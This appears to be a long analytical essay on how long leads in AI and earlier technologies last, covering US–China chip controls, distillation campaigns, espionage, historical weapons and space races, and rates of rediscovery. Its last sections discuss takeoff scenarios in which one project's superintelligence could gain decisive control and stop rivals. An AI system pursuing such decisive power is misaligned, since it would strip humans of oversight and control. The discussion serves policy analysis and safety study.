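The American government has more power over this chain than anyone else, although much of the chain is abroad. American export law also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. In 2022 the United States began to ban TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. No company could cut off a competitor's chip supply in the same way. If Nvidia refused to supply a developer, that developer could rent Google's or Amazon's chips.

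China makes its own AI chips, but they are much worse than Nvidia's. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* includes a forecast that no Chinese chip will match Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, until the last quarter of 2027. By then Nvidia's newest chip should have 26 times the performance of Huawei's.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. In October 2026, Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* put the American advantage in total compute at about nine to one. The two estimates are compatible if the average American chip has about three times the computing power of the average Chinese chip.

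Chinese compute is also divided among many companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) combined. CSIS therefore thinks national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one developer to match its American competitors. Money is another limit. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

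China can withhold rare earth metals in return. It refines most of the world's supply, which manufacturers need for many kinds of electronic equipment. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that policymakers who look only at chips, cloud computing and models overlook China's growing position in the lower layers of the supply chain. China also has plenty of electricity, though AI Futures Project considers this a small advantage as long as chips are scarcer than power.

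A company can therefore own a model without controlling what the model depends on. If TSMC's factories stopped work, OpenAI could still run its existing models on chips already in data centres, but it would struggle to get enough new chips for a much larger one. Groves controlled far more of his supply chain when he built the atomic bomb, from buying the ore to final assembly. A company also needs its own government's consent. In June 2026 the American government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models because of security concerns, according to AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). Anthropic was offering a newer Fable model by the autumn.

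### How capability leaves a leader

A follower can gain from a leader in six main ways, and each gives it only part of what it needs.

| Route | What the follower gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Ideas and methods | Compute, data and practical skill |
| Open-weight releases | A complete model | Chips to run it and the ability to build the next one |
| Staff who change employer | Tacit knowledge | Compute and data |
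| Distillation | Examples of selected skills | A capable model of its own and compute to train it |
| Smuggled or rented chips | Compute | Methods, data and staff |
| Theft | Weights or unpublished methods | Chips to run the model or apply the methods |

Published papers have probably spread more knowledge of how to build AI than any other route, but nobody can measure their effect, because every developer relies on them. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all leading language models, in 2017. Ideas also spread from China to the United States. *America First* credits Chinese developers with several techniques now central to the design of American models.

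Open-weight releases give away the most capability at once. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It posted the weights later that month for anyone to download, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 80-gigabyte H100 chips, so a small company could afford to run the model but not to train it. The leading American companies keep their best weights private, so open-weight releases now spread capability mainly from China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers are building products on Chinese open-weight models.

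Some of what researchers know is not written down. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of research taste, the ability to tell which problems and approaches are promising. Students absorb it over years of working with a good supervisor. A leading developer can do little to keep researchers who have this knowledge, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. But hiring these researchers is not enough to catch up. For example, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals with enormous pay offers in 2025, and in late 2026 it was still not among the three leading developers. No one has published a good estimate of how much AI capability researchers carry between countries.

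### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its own "student" model on answers from a strong "teacher" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

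One of the papers describes a typical case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because developers can keep the answer to an expensive question and reuse it.

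Distillation cannot reproduce all of the teacher model's abilities, and the student model's developer still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. Their joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

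Some of the details are hard to accept as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August. Those two models could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone may download.

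The best figures on the scale of distillation come from Anthropic, which is an interested party. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* adds up the company's disclosures from February and June 2026. Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies:

- Alibaba, more than 28.8 million
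- MiniMax, more than 13 million
- Moonshot, more than 3.4 million
- DeepSeek, about 150,000

These totals do not show how much the companies learned. Pre-training a large model takes trillions of tokens, so billions of distilled tokens cannot replace it. But they can matter a great deal in post-training, where a small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or write software.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power. Chinese officials had made a similar defence in private talks in July. They said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft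 of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation in general but contain no instruction to use American models.

The technique is legal and common. The dispute is over whether companies used deception to get answers they had agreed not to use in this way, and how much those answers helped. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing distillation as one of several factors, along with progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

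Test scores cannot settle this, because they do not show where a model's abilities came from. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's general index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The gap grew during 2025, when, according to the agencies, several distillation campaigns were under way. It might have grown more without them, but distillation was evidently not enough to keep the gap from widening.

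There is better evidence that losing access hurts. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had improved their safeguards against distillation, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot responded to the same safeguards by switching to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic had shut it out. One company cannot stop distillation alone if a rival with a model nearly as good does not block it too.

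### Smuggled and rented chips

American chip controls have slowed China's AI development but have not stopped it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that the controls work better against a whole industry than against a single training run. A company may get enough chips to train one good model, but it needs many more to run experiments and serve millions of customers.

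Smuggling is hard to measure. ChinaTalk's discussion leaves open even how many of Huawei's own chips came from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and how many from TSMC. If TSMC made most of them, many chips got past the controls, but China's factories are also less capable than they seem.

Chinese companies could rent time on Nvidia chips in other countries, so they did not need to smuggle them. The New York Times reported, for example, that a company had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. On 19 November 2026 the American government brought in a rule to restrict this. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

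*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes an American rule on the supply of advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world. Suppliers need a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each, whereas training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Linked data centres count as one. A data centre that already sells this much compute to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,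 with an exception for American companies.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to sources cited by The Business Times. Z.AI's delayed model could slip to early 2027 or later. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot's forecast assumes the worst case, but the forecast shows how much a company's release schedule affects its lag behind the leaders. Suppose that each new Moonshot model is three months behind the leaders on the day it comes out, and that the leaders improve steadily. Just before its next release, Moonshot would be nine months behind if it released models every six months, and fifteen months behind if it released them every twelve.

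Chinese developers are losing access to overseas chips and to American models at about the same time. If they fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which loss caused it.

Rented computing is the easiest of the six routes to close because the owner of the chips can end the contract, whereas nobody can take back a published paper or an open-weight model. The new rule also dropped a special export category for some model weights. The government had created that category in January 2025 and decided four months later not to enforce it.

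### Do spies gain more from ideas or from compute?

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that spies matter less if the scaling hypothesis is true, meaning that training larger models with existing methods will eventually produce far more powerful AI. In that case the leader's advantage lies in its chips, and there may be no single secret as valuable as the design of the plutonium bomb. If progress instead depends on new ideas, one short document could let a rival catch up.

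Stealing the leader's method removes the advantage that came from the method but leaves the advantage in chips. Suppose the leader has nine units of compute and the follower has one. The leader then finds a method that makes each unit twice as productive, which raises its effective advantage to 18 to 1. If a spy copies the method for the follower, the ratio returns to 9 to 1.

Stealing weights has a different effect, because a thief who copies a finished model avoids the whole cost of training it. The more compute training takes, the more the theft saves. Spies may gain a great deal even if the scaling hypothesis is true, provided they can take the model itself. The follower would still have fewer chips on which to run copies, and it would need its own compute and skilled staff to develop the next model. In AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both weights and methods, but a lack of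 compute keeps it three to six months behind the United States until the end of 2028. The scenario is a forecast rather than evidence, and a three-month lead is too short to rely on with much confidence.

Controls on materials and controls on information also depend on each other. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war, but spies helped the Soviet Union develop a plutonium bomb, for which lower-grade ore was good enough. Chip controls would similarly be less effective if a rival obtained secret methods for training models with fewer chips.

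We know little about how much has been stolen, because successful thieves have good reason to hide it. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. Parrack does not expect the leading developers to withstand a foreign state's spies without outside help. He calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight by theft or distillation.

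### The gap if the leader slowed down

In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for slower development on safety grounds. A common objection is that China would catch up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the present lag does not show what the gap would be if the United States slowed down, which depends on where Chinese capabilities come from. Some come from China's own compute, talent and data. Others come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying, returning researchers and the use of American models in research.

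Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower, and both normally advance at the same speed. The leader then works at half speed for a year and makes six months' worth of progress. A follower that relies entirely on its own work makes twelve months' worth and catches up. If half of the follower's progress comes from the leader, that half slows down too, so the follower makes nine months' worth and is still three months behind. If the leader also cuts off everything the follower was taking from it, the follower makes only six months' worth, and the gap stays at six months.

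In practice the follower would not slow down immediately, because it could keep learning from models the leader had already released. No one knows the true share. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because they think it contributes a lot and would be comparatively easy to stop. *America First* also predicts that slowing American models would slow open-weight models elsewhere.

Parrack reaches a similar conclusion from the difference in compute. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, but that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. The American company could therefore match its rival's speed with less than a third of its compute and spend the rest on safety and security. The American advantage would be smaller if the Chinese government pooled several companies'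 chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues more modestly that safety measures cost too little to decide the race.

These arguments are more convincing for a short slowdown than for a long one, because the American advantage in chips may not last. AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its controls no better than it has so far. Strict enforcement that also covered manufacturing equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. A slowdown of a year or two would end well before either date.

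## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Leads in AI are shorter than most leads in earlier technologies. The table uses one achievement for each technology. A rival counts as close if it already had most of what it needed when the leader succeeded.

| Achievement | First | Rivals at the time | Kept secret | Lead over the second | Lead over the third | What ended the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
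| Atomic bomb test | United States | Four, none close | Almost everything, then the design | 4 years (Soviet Union) | 7 years (Britain) | Soviet crash programme, helped by spies |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb test | United States | One, lacking the key idea | The design | 3 years (Soviet Union) | 5 years (Britain) | Independent rediscovery |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union | One, close | The rocket and its designer | 4 months (United States) | 8 years (France) | Rockets the Americans already had |
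| Aeroplane flying a full circuit | Wright brothers | Several, none close | The machine, but not its control system | 3 years 4 months (Farman) | Under 4 years (other pilots in France) | French builders' own progress |
| Jet aircraft flight | Germany | One, close | The engines, once governments paid for them | 20 months (Britain) | 3 years (United States) | Britain's own engine |
| Long-distance packet network | United States | One, close (Britain) | Very little | A few years (France) | Unclear | Rivals' own networks |
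| Public-key method using primes | GCHQ | None known | Everything | 3 years 4 months (MIT) | About the same, because MIT published | Independent rediscovery |
| Germ weapons using genetic engineering | Soviet Union | None, since the United States had stopped | The whole programme | Unclear | Unclear | Soviet collapse and Yeltsin's order |
| Stealth aircraft flight | United States | None close | The aircraft, until 1988 | 32 years (Russia) | 33 years (China) | Russian and Chinese programmes |
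| AI at GPT-4's level | OpenAI | At least two, both close | Weights and methods | 11 months (Google) | 12 months (Anthropic) | Rivals' own models |
| Best AI of late 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, depending on the test | Each other and several Chinese developers | Weights, methods and unreleased models | Probably weeks | 2–8 months to the best Chinese developer | First place keeps changing hands |

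The third actor's lag depends heavily on whether the second shares its technology. MIT published its method, so everyone had it immediately. Britain gave the Americans its jet engine. The United States did not give France a satellite launcher, and France took almost eight more years to build one.

### Four patterns and their exceptions

Ideas usually arose in several places, but large construction happened in one. Ord distinguishes "insight", sudden progress by a few talented people, from "grind", steady progress through money and ordinary labour. By his figures, all the scientific work took only 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. Physicists in several countries supplied the insight, but only the United States could pay for the grind during the war.

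AI is the strongest counterexample to the idea that expensive construction happens in one place. Three American companies train frontier models at the same time, and Chinese companies follow within months, probably because more organisations can afford the expense. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend an average of about $160 billion each in 2026, several times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Construction happens in one place only when just one actor is able and willing to pay for it.

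Almost everyone also missed some ideas that took few resources to develop, including the Wrights' method of control and the gas centrifuge. During the war, American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on separating uranium with centrifuges. Small Soviet and American teams later made them work with existing engineering techniques, and the centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it.

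A successful demonstration often speeds up rivals because it removes the risk of paying for something impossible, and it has the most effect when doubt is the main obstacle. Suppose a weapon is worth 30 units to a government and a programme to build it costs 10. If the government sees a one-in-four chance that the weapon can work, the programme is worth 7.5 on average, less than it costs. Once a rival has tested the weapon, the same programme is worth close to 30. This fits Stalin's decision to expand the Soviet bomb programme after Hiroshima, but not the case of stealth aircraft, since Russia knew for decades that stealth worked but lacked the materials and the money.

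Shortages of materials can delay a rival more than secrecy does. In 1943 Soviet physicists had far too little uranium for a graphite reactor. A heavy-water reactor needs only one or two tonnes of uranium, which they had, but they had very little heavy water. Stolen documents could not fix these shortages. But uranium became less scarce within a few years, once the Soviet state searched seriously for ore. GCHQ's cryptography is the clearest exception, because it needed no scarce material, yet secrecy gave the agency a lead of more than three years. Control of a material lasts only until rivals find more of it or a substitute, which is why forecasts of China's chip production matter so much for AI.

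Selling a product can give knowledge away. Soviet engineers copied the jet engines that Rolls-Royce sold them, and Chinese developers have trained models on the answers of American models. But only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet machines, even though chipmakers can examine them every day. A buyer learns what the machine does but not how ASML's suppliers make the parts. AI models are easier to learn from because their answers can be used to train other models.

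### How common is independent rediscovery?

Sociologists have collected examples of independent rediscovery for more than a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that two or more people made at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor. Robert Merton added a condition in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, arguing that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are also paying attention to the problem.

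The law professor Mark Lemley applied this to patents. Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, argues that nearly all important inventions have several independent inventors. He gives several reasons:

- Many people notice the same new demand.
- A part such as a battery becomes cheap enough for a whole set of new products.
- Most inventions are small steps from what everyone in the field already knows.
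- Physics allows only a few designs to work.

He also cites research which found that 90 to 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against people who developed the invention independently, not copiers.

Katznelson and Howells, who also dispute the harm attributed to the Wrights' patent, replied in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) that Lemley got his facts wrong about Edison, the Wrights, Watt and others. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley maintained that the famous inventors had made important but incremental contributions, often at about the same time as lesser-known people. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects more generally that Lemley assumes "simultaneous" inventors had the same invention when they did not.

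Lemley's summary of the Wrights' work is too dismissive. He writes that their aeroplane did not work very well and that others quickly surpassed it, but no European matched its half-hour flights of 1905 for about three years. The objection about loose similarity also matters to the question of control, because a rival with a similar idea that does not work has not ended the leader's monopoly.

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) deals with this by grading the evidence. Potter took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia list. For each one, he asked whether someone else had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, had seriously tried to build it, or had succeeded or nearly succeeded. For example, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926 but probably never built one, so he counts only as having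 described it. Potter found some independent effort for 105 of the inventions (55 per cent), and a second success or near-success for 72 (38 per cent). The stricter count is well short of "nearly all", but it is still high. It may include efforts that were not independent, since inventors may have known of each other's work without leaving any record.

All these counts begin with inventions that became famous. Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of multiple discoveries shows only that they are possible. Measuring how common they are requires starting from all discoveries. This is nearly possible in structural biology, where almost all researchers deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication. Two or more teams had worked independently on the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases. A 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists implies a similar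 figure, about 2.5 per cent per project. For American patents, the rate of formal disputes over who invented something first was only about 0.02 per cent.

If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is *p* each year, the chance that nobody does in 20 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. With *p* at 2 to 3 per cent, that is 54 to 67 per cent, so nobody else would publish most ordinary ideas within 20 years. Clancy stresses that important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the extra people raise *p* to 10 per cent, the chance that nobody else publishes the idea in 20 years falls to 12 per cent.

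Even at a rediscovery rate of 10 per cent a year, a discoverer would have a 50 per cent chance of remaining the only one for more than six years. Most of the leads in the table were shorter. Governments and companies that know they are in a race probably rediscover faster than scientists in general, and some of them also had help from spies, publications or sales.

Separated groups may also start working on different problems. During the First World War, scientists on each side cited the other side's papers far less, and their research topics became less similar. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians solved problems that Americans had been stuck on for decades. A secret AI laboratory might likewise find something that nobody outside is looking for. Such a discovery could stay private much longer than an improvement that every developer is trying to make.

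### Bostrom's table of technology races

Bostrom's table compares when different countries first had six military or space technologies. The gaps between the two superpowers shown below are his. The last column is based on his dates but leaves out Britain's long-range missiles, which Ord notes were bought from the United States.

| Technology | First | Gap to the other superpower | Next country, after the first |
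|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 months | Britain, 7 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 months | Britain, 5 years |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 months | France, 8 years |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 month | China, 42 years |
| ICBM | United States, 1959 | 4 months | China, 12 years |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 months | Britain, 9 years |

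Half of the superpower gaps are four months or less, and none is longer than five years. Several depend on which achievement Bostrom chose. The fusion gap would be nine months if the Soviet test of 1953 counted. The one-month gap for human spaceflight is based on Alan Shepard's flight in May 1961, which did not reach orbit. An American first orbited the Earth ten months after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin. For ICBMs, the choice also affects which country led. Bostrom's dates, which fit the missiles' entry into service, put the United States first, but the Soviet R-7 was the first to fly its full range.

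In the table, when two very large states both badly wanted a weapon or a space achievement, the second was at most a few years behind the first. The table cannot show how long a lead lasts against a country that is poorer or less interested, though the last column suggests that it can last decades. It also does not give a typical lead for companies, since all six races were between the same two governments.

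Bostrom thinks globalisation and better surveillance may shorten such gaps but not eliminate them, because one project will happen to have better staff or choose a better approach. A rival may need many months to switch to that approach, even if it can watch everything the leader does. The lag of several months between American and Chinese AI developers fits this view, although restricted access to chips also contributes to the lag.

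### Ord's estimate of how quickly secrets leak

Based on Soviet spying, Ord expects that even if an AI project were as secure as Los Alamos, the key ideas behind each breakthrough would leak "in roughly 2 months to 2 years". Rivals would then be close behind, leaving the leader almost no time to make its system safe. He concludes that developers cannot put off research on safety and control until just before they reach general intelligence.

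Ord's own dates mostly fit this range. Moscow had a summary of the MAUD report two months after the British committee finished it, and a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb three months after the first test. The idea of using plutonium took longer to reach Soviet physicists, arriving about two years after American chemists isolated the element but almost three years after American physicists predicted its value for a bomb.

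These dates show how quickly ideas reached a rival, not how quickly the rival could use them. The Soviet Union needed almost four more years to test a copy of the bomb, because it first had to make the plutonium. Ord's argument is therefore weakest in the step from a leaked idea to close competition. For AI, that step holds if a rival already has enough compute and skilled staff to use the idea, as OpenAI would with an idea from Anthropic. A rival short of chips could have the method and still be unable to train the model.

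Ord himself raises another objection, which is that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and it had an existing network of agents and many sympathisers in the West. He nevertheless guesses that spying will stay effective, and suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers as communism once did. His range is best read as a warning to a developer whose safety plan depends on keeping an idea secret for several years. It is based on too few leaks, all from one programme, to be a reliable forecast.

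### The case against comparing AI with the bomb

The eight leads in the first table that have firm dates lasted just over six years on average. Without stealth aircraft, the average falls to under two and a half years. The average is not a good basis for predicting how long a lead in AI will last, because one case can change it so much and it leaves out any programme still secret.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. According to these works, AI differs from nuclear technology mainly in that it is software and therefore harder to monitor, it improves much faster, private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Some works compare chips with uranium, but chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect,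 and nothing in the nuclear case resembles the release of a model's weights.

Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison because it gives analysts concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples such as the failed Baruch Plan, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires AI and the bomb to be very similar, and finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not help anyone estimate how long a lead will last, because that requires the technologies to spread in similar ways.

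They differ in at least three ways that affect this:

- A developer can copy a finished model as often as it likes, while every atomic bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium.
- Companies sell access to their models, while the United States never put its bombs on the market.
- AI improves with use. A developer can learn from its customers' requests and use its models to help build better ones. A stored bomb does nothing to improve the next design.

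Copying and selling should shorten a lead, while improvement through use could lengthen it. We therefore cannot tell from the nuclear case whether a lead in AI would be shorter or longer than the nuclear one.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that might eventually help people harm millions. She finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. But a president's order causes the harm directly, whereas a released model causes it through the many people who misuse it. The head of an AI company can therefore start the spread of a capability without being able to direct or reverse it.

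The historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to the comparison on economic grounds in a *Financial Times* column published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"). Contractors profited from the nuclear arms race, but the state planned and paid for it. AI grew out of search engines and advertising, funded first by the technology companies' own cash and later by Wall Street. The industry's leaders have large conflicts of interest, so when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development, people immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their fragile monopoly.

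A company would find it hard to behave like the Manhattan Project, for the reason Tooze gives. Groves could spend for three years without showing anyone a product. A company that owes money to investors has to sell access to its models, and every sale gives rivals something to study. If a government paid for the work itself, it would remove the pressure to sell, so this difference depends on who funds AI and could change.

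Scott Alexander questions the idea of a race in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Edison and Ford became rich, but nobody "won" electricity or cars in a way that changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has both. He thinks people remember the race for the atomic bomb because a country either has the bomb or does not. He compares AI to the stealth bomber instead, because a country two years behind still has AI that is only slightly worse.

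Stealth is an awkward example for him, because the American lead lasted for decades and rivals' aircraft were far easier to detect on radar. His description of AI has held up better. Chinese developers have been months behind since he wrote, and have had capable models throughout. But small differences in general ability can matter greatly for a particular task. A slightly better model might find a weakness in a widely used cipher that other models miss. Its developer could then read messages that rivals cannot, until someone else finds the weakness or users change the cipher.

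Alexander makes one exception to his argument, for a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a rival six months ahead in the evening could be a technological era ahead by the next morning. He doubts this will happen while compute limits progress, but accepts that if it did, there would be a race to win.

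## Could faster AI progress turn a small lead into lasting control?

The main reason to think even a short lead in AI could give lasting power is that AI can help build better AI. If this makes progress fast enough, a developer could gain as much in a few months as earlier leaders gained in decades.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's case for a single winner has five steps:

1. A project builds AI of roughly human level, which then does much of the work of improving itself.
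2. The takeoff from there to superintelligence lasts a certain time.
3. One project starts its takeoff before anyone else.
4. If that project's lead is longer than the takeoff, it finishes before the second project begins.
5. With a superintelligence, it can stop the second project from ever catching up.

The fourth step is arithmetic, so critics mostly dispute how long a takeoff would last and how much power a superintelligence would give its owner. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a fast takeoff would probably produce one winner, a slow one probably would not, and a moderate one might or might not.

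Given the leads of late 2026, even a fairly short takeoff might not leave one company without close rivals. If the takeoff lasted three months, an American company two weeks behind would finish two weeks after the leader, although a Chinese developer six months behind would not yet have started when the leader finished. A two-week lead could still matter, because much of the progress may come at the end, but the leader would have to act within those two weeks.

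### Could one project outrun everyone else?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this question. "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that develops a set of tools that improve one another. It keeps the best versions to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to such a plan. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that building good tools takes thousands of small insights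 as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also wrote that the best competitor gets further ahead if competitors have unequal resources, if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. The lead narrows if information leaks or competitors share standards. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier changes mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

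Yudkowsky accepted these conditions and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better AI can do some of the engineering itself, while a better computer mouse only makes an engineer slightly faster. He thought recursivity, together with the advantage of earlier wins, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea, and did not see why AIs would build on their own successes more than human teams do.

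Hanson's view fits the record up to 2026 better than Yudkowsky's does. Three companies share the lead, and information leaks from all of them. But Yudkowsky was describing a feedback loop that hardly existed until recently, so this record can't refute him.

### Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas

In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for a way one project could pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. He assumed that each project can use all public innovations plus any it has kept to itself.

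Suppose the leading project finds and hoards 12 innovations a year, the second finds and hoards 10, and the rest of the world publishes 100. After three years the leader can use 336, the second project 330 and everyone else 300. The leader has the most, although it made only about a tenth of the discoveries. Its lead over the second project grows by two innovations a year, and would grow faster if having more innovations made it easier to find new ones.

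Kokotajlo based his estimate of a decisive lead on the Industrial Revolution. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he believes a great power 30 years ahead could have conquered the world. No great power ever got that far ahead. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs took blueprints and expertise past customs officials.

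If progress becomes 10 times faster, three years should bring as much change as 30 years did at the earlier pace, and if it becomes 100 times faster, less than four months should be enough. Kokotajlo thought a lead of about a year was normal for technology projects, and gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. In the example above, the second project is six innovations behind after three years, but it gains access to 110 a year, so it needs only about 20 days to reach the leader's present total. If everyone becomes ten times as productive, it needs two days.

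Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. He likens public discoveries to a strong wind behind both cars that shortens the time between them. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching one to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

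The correction matters less if the leader does much of the research itself. Kokotajlo still thinks a company with 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

### Leaks and sales in 2026

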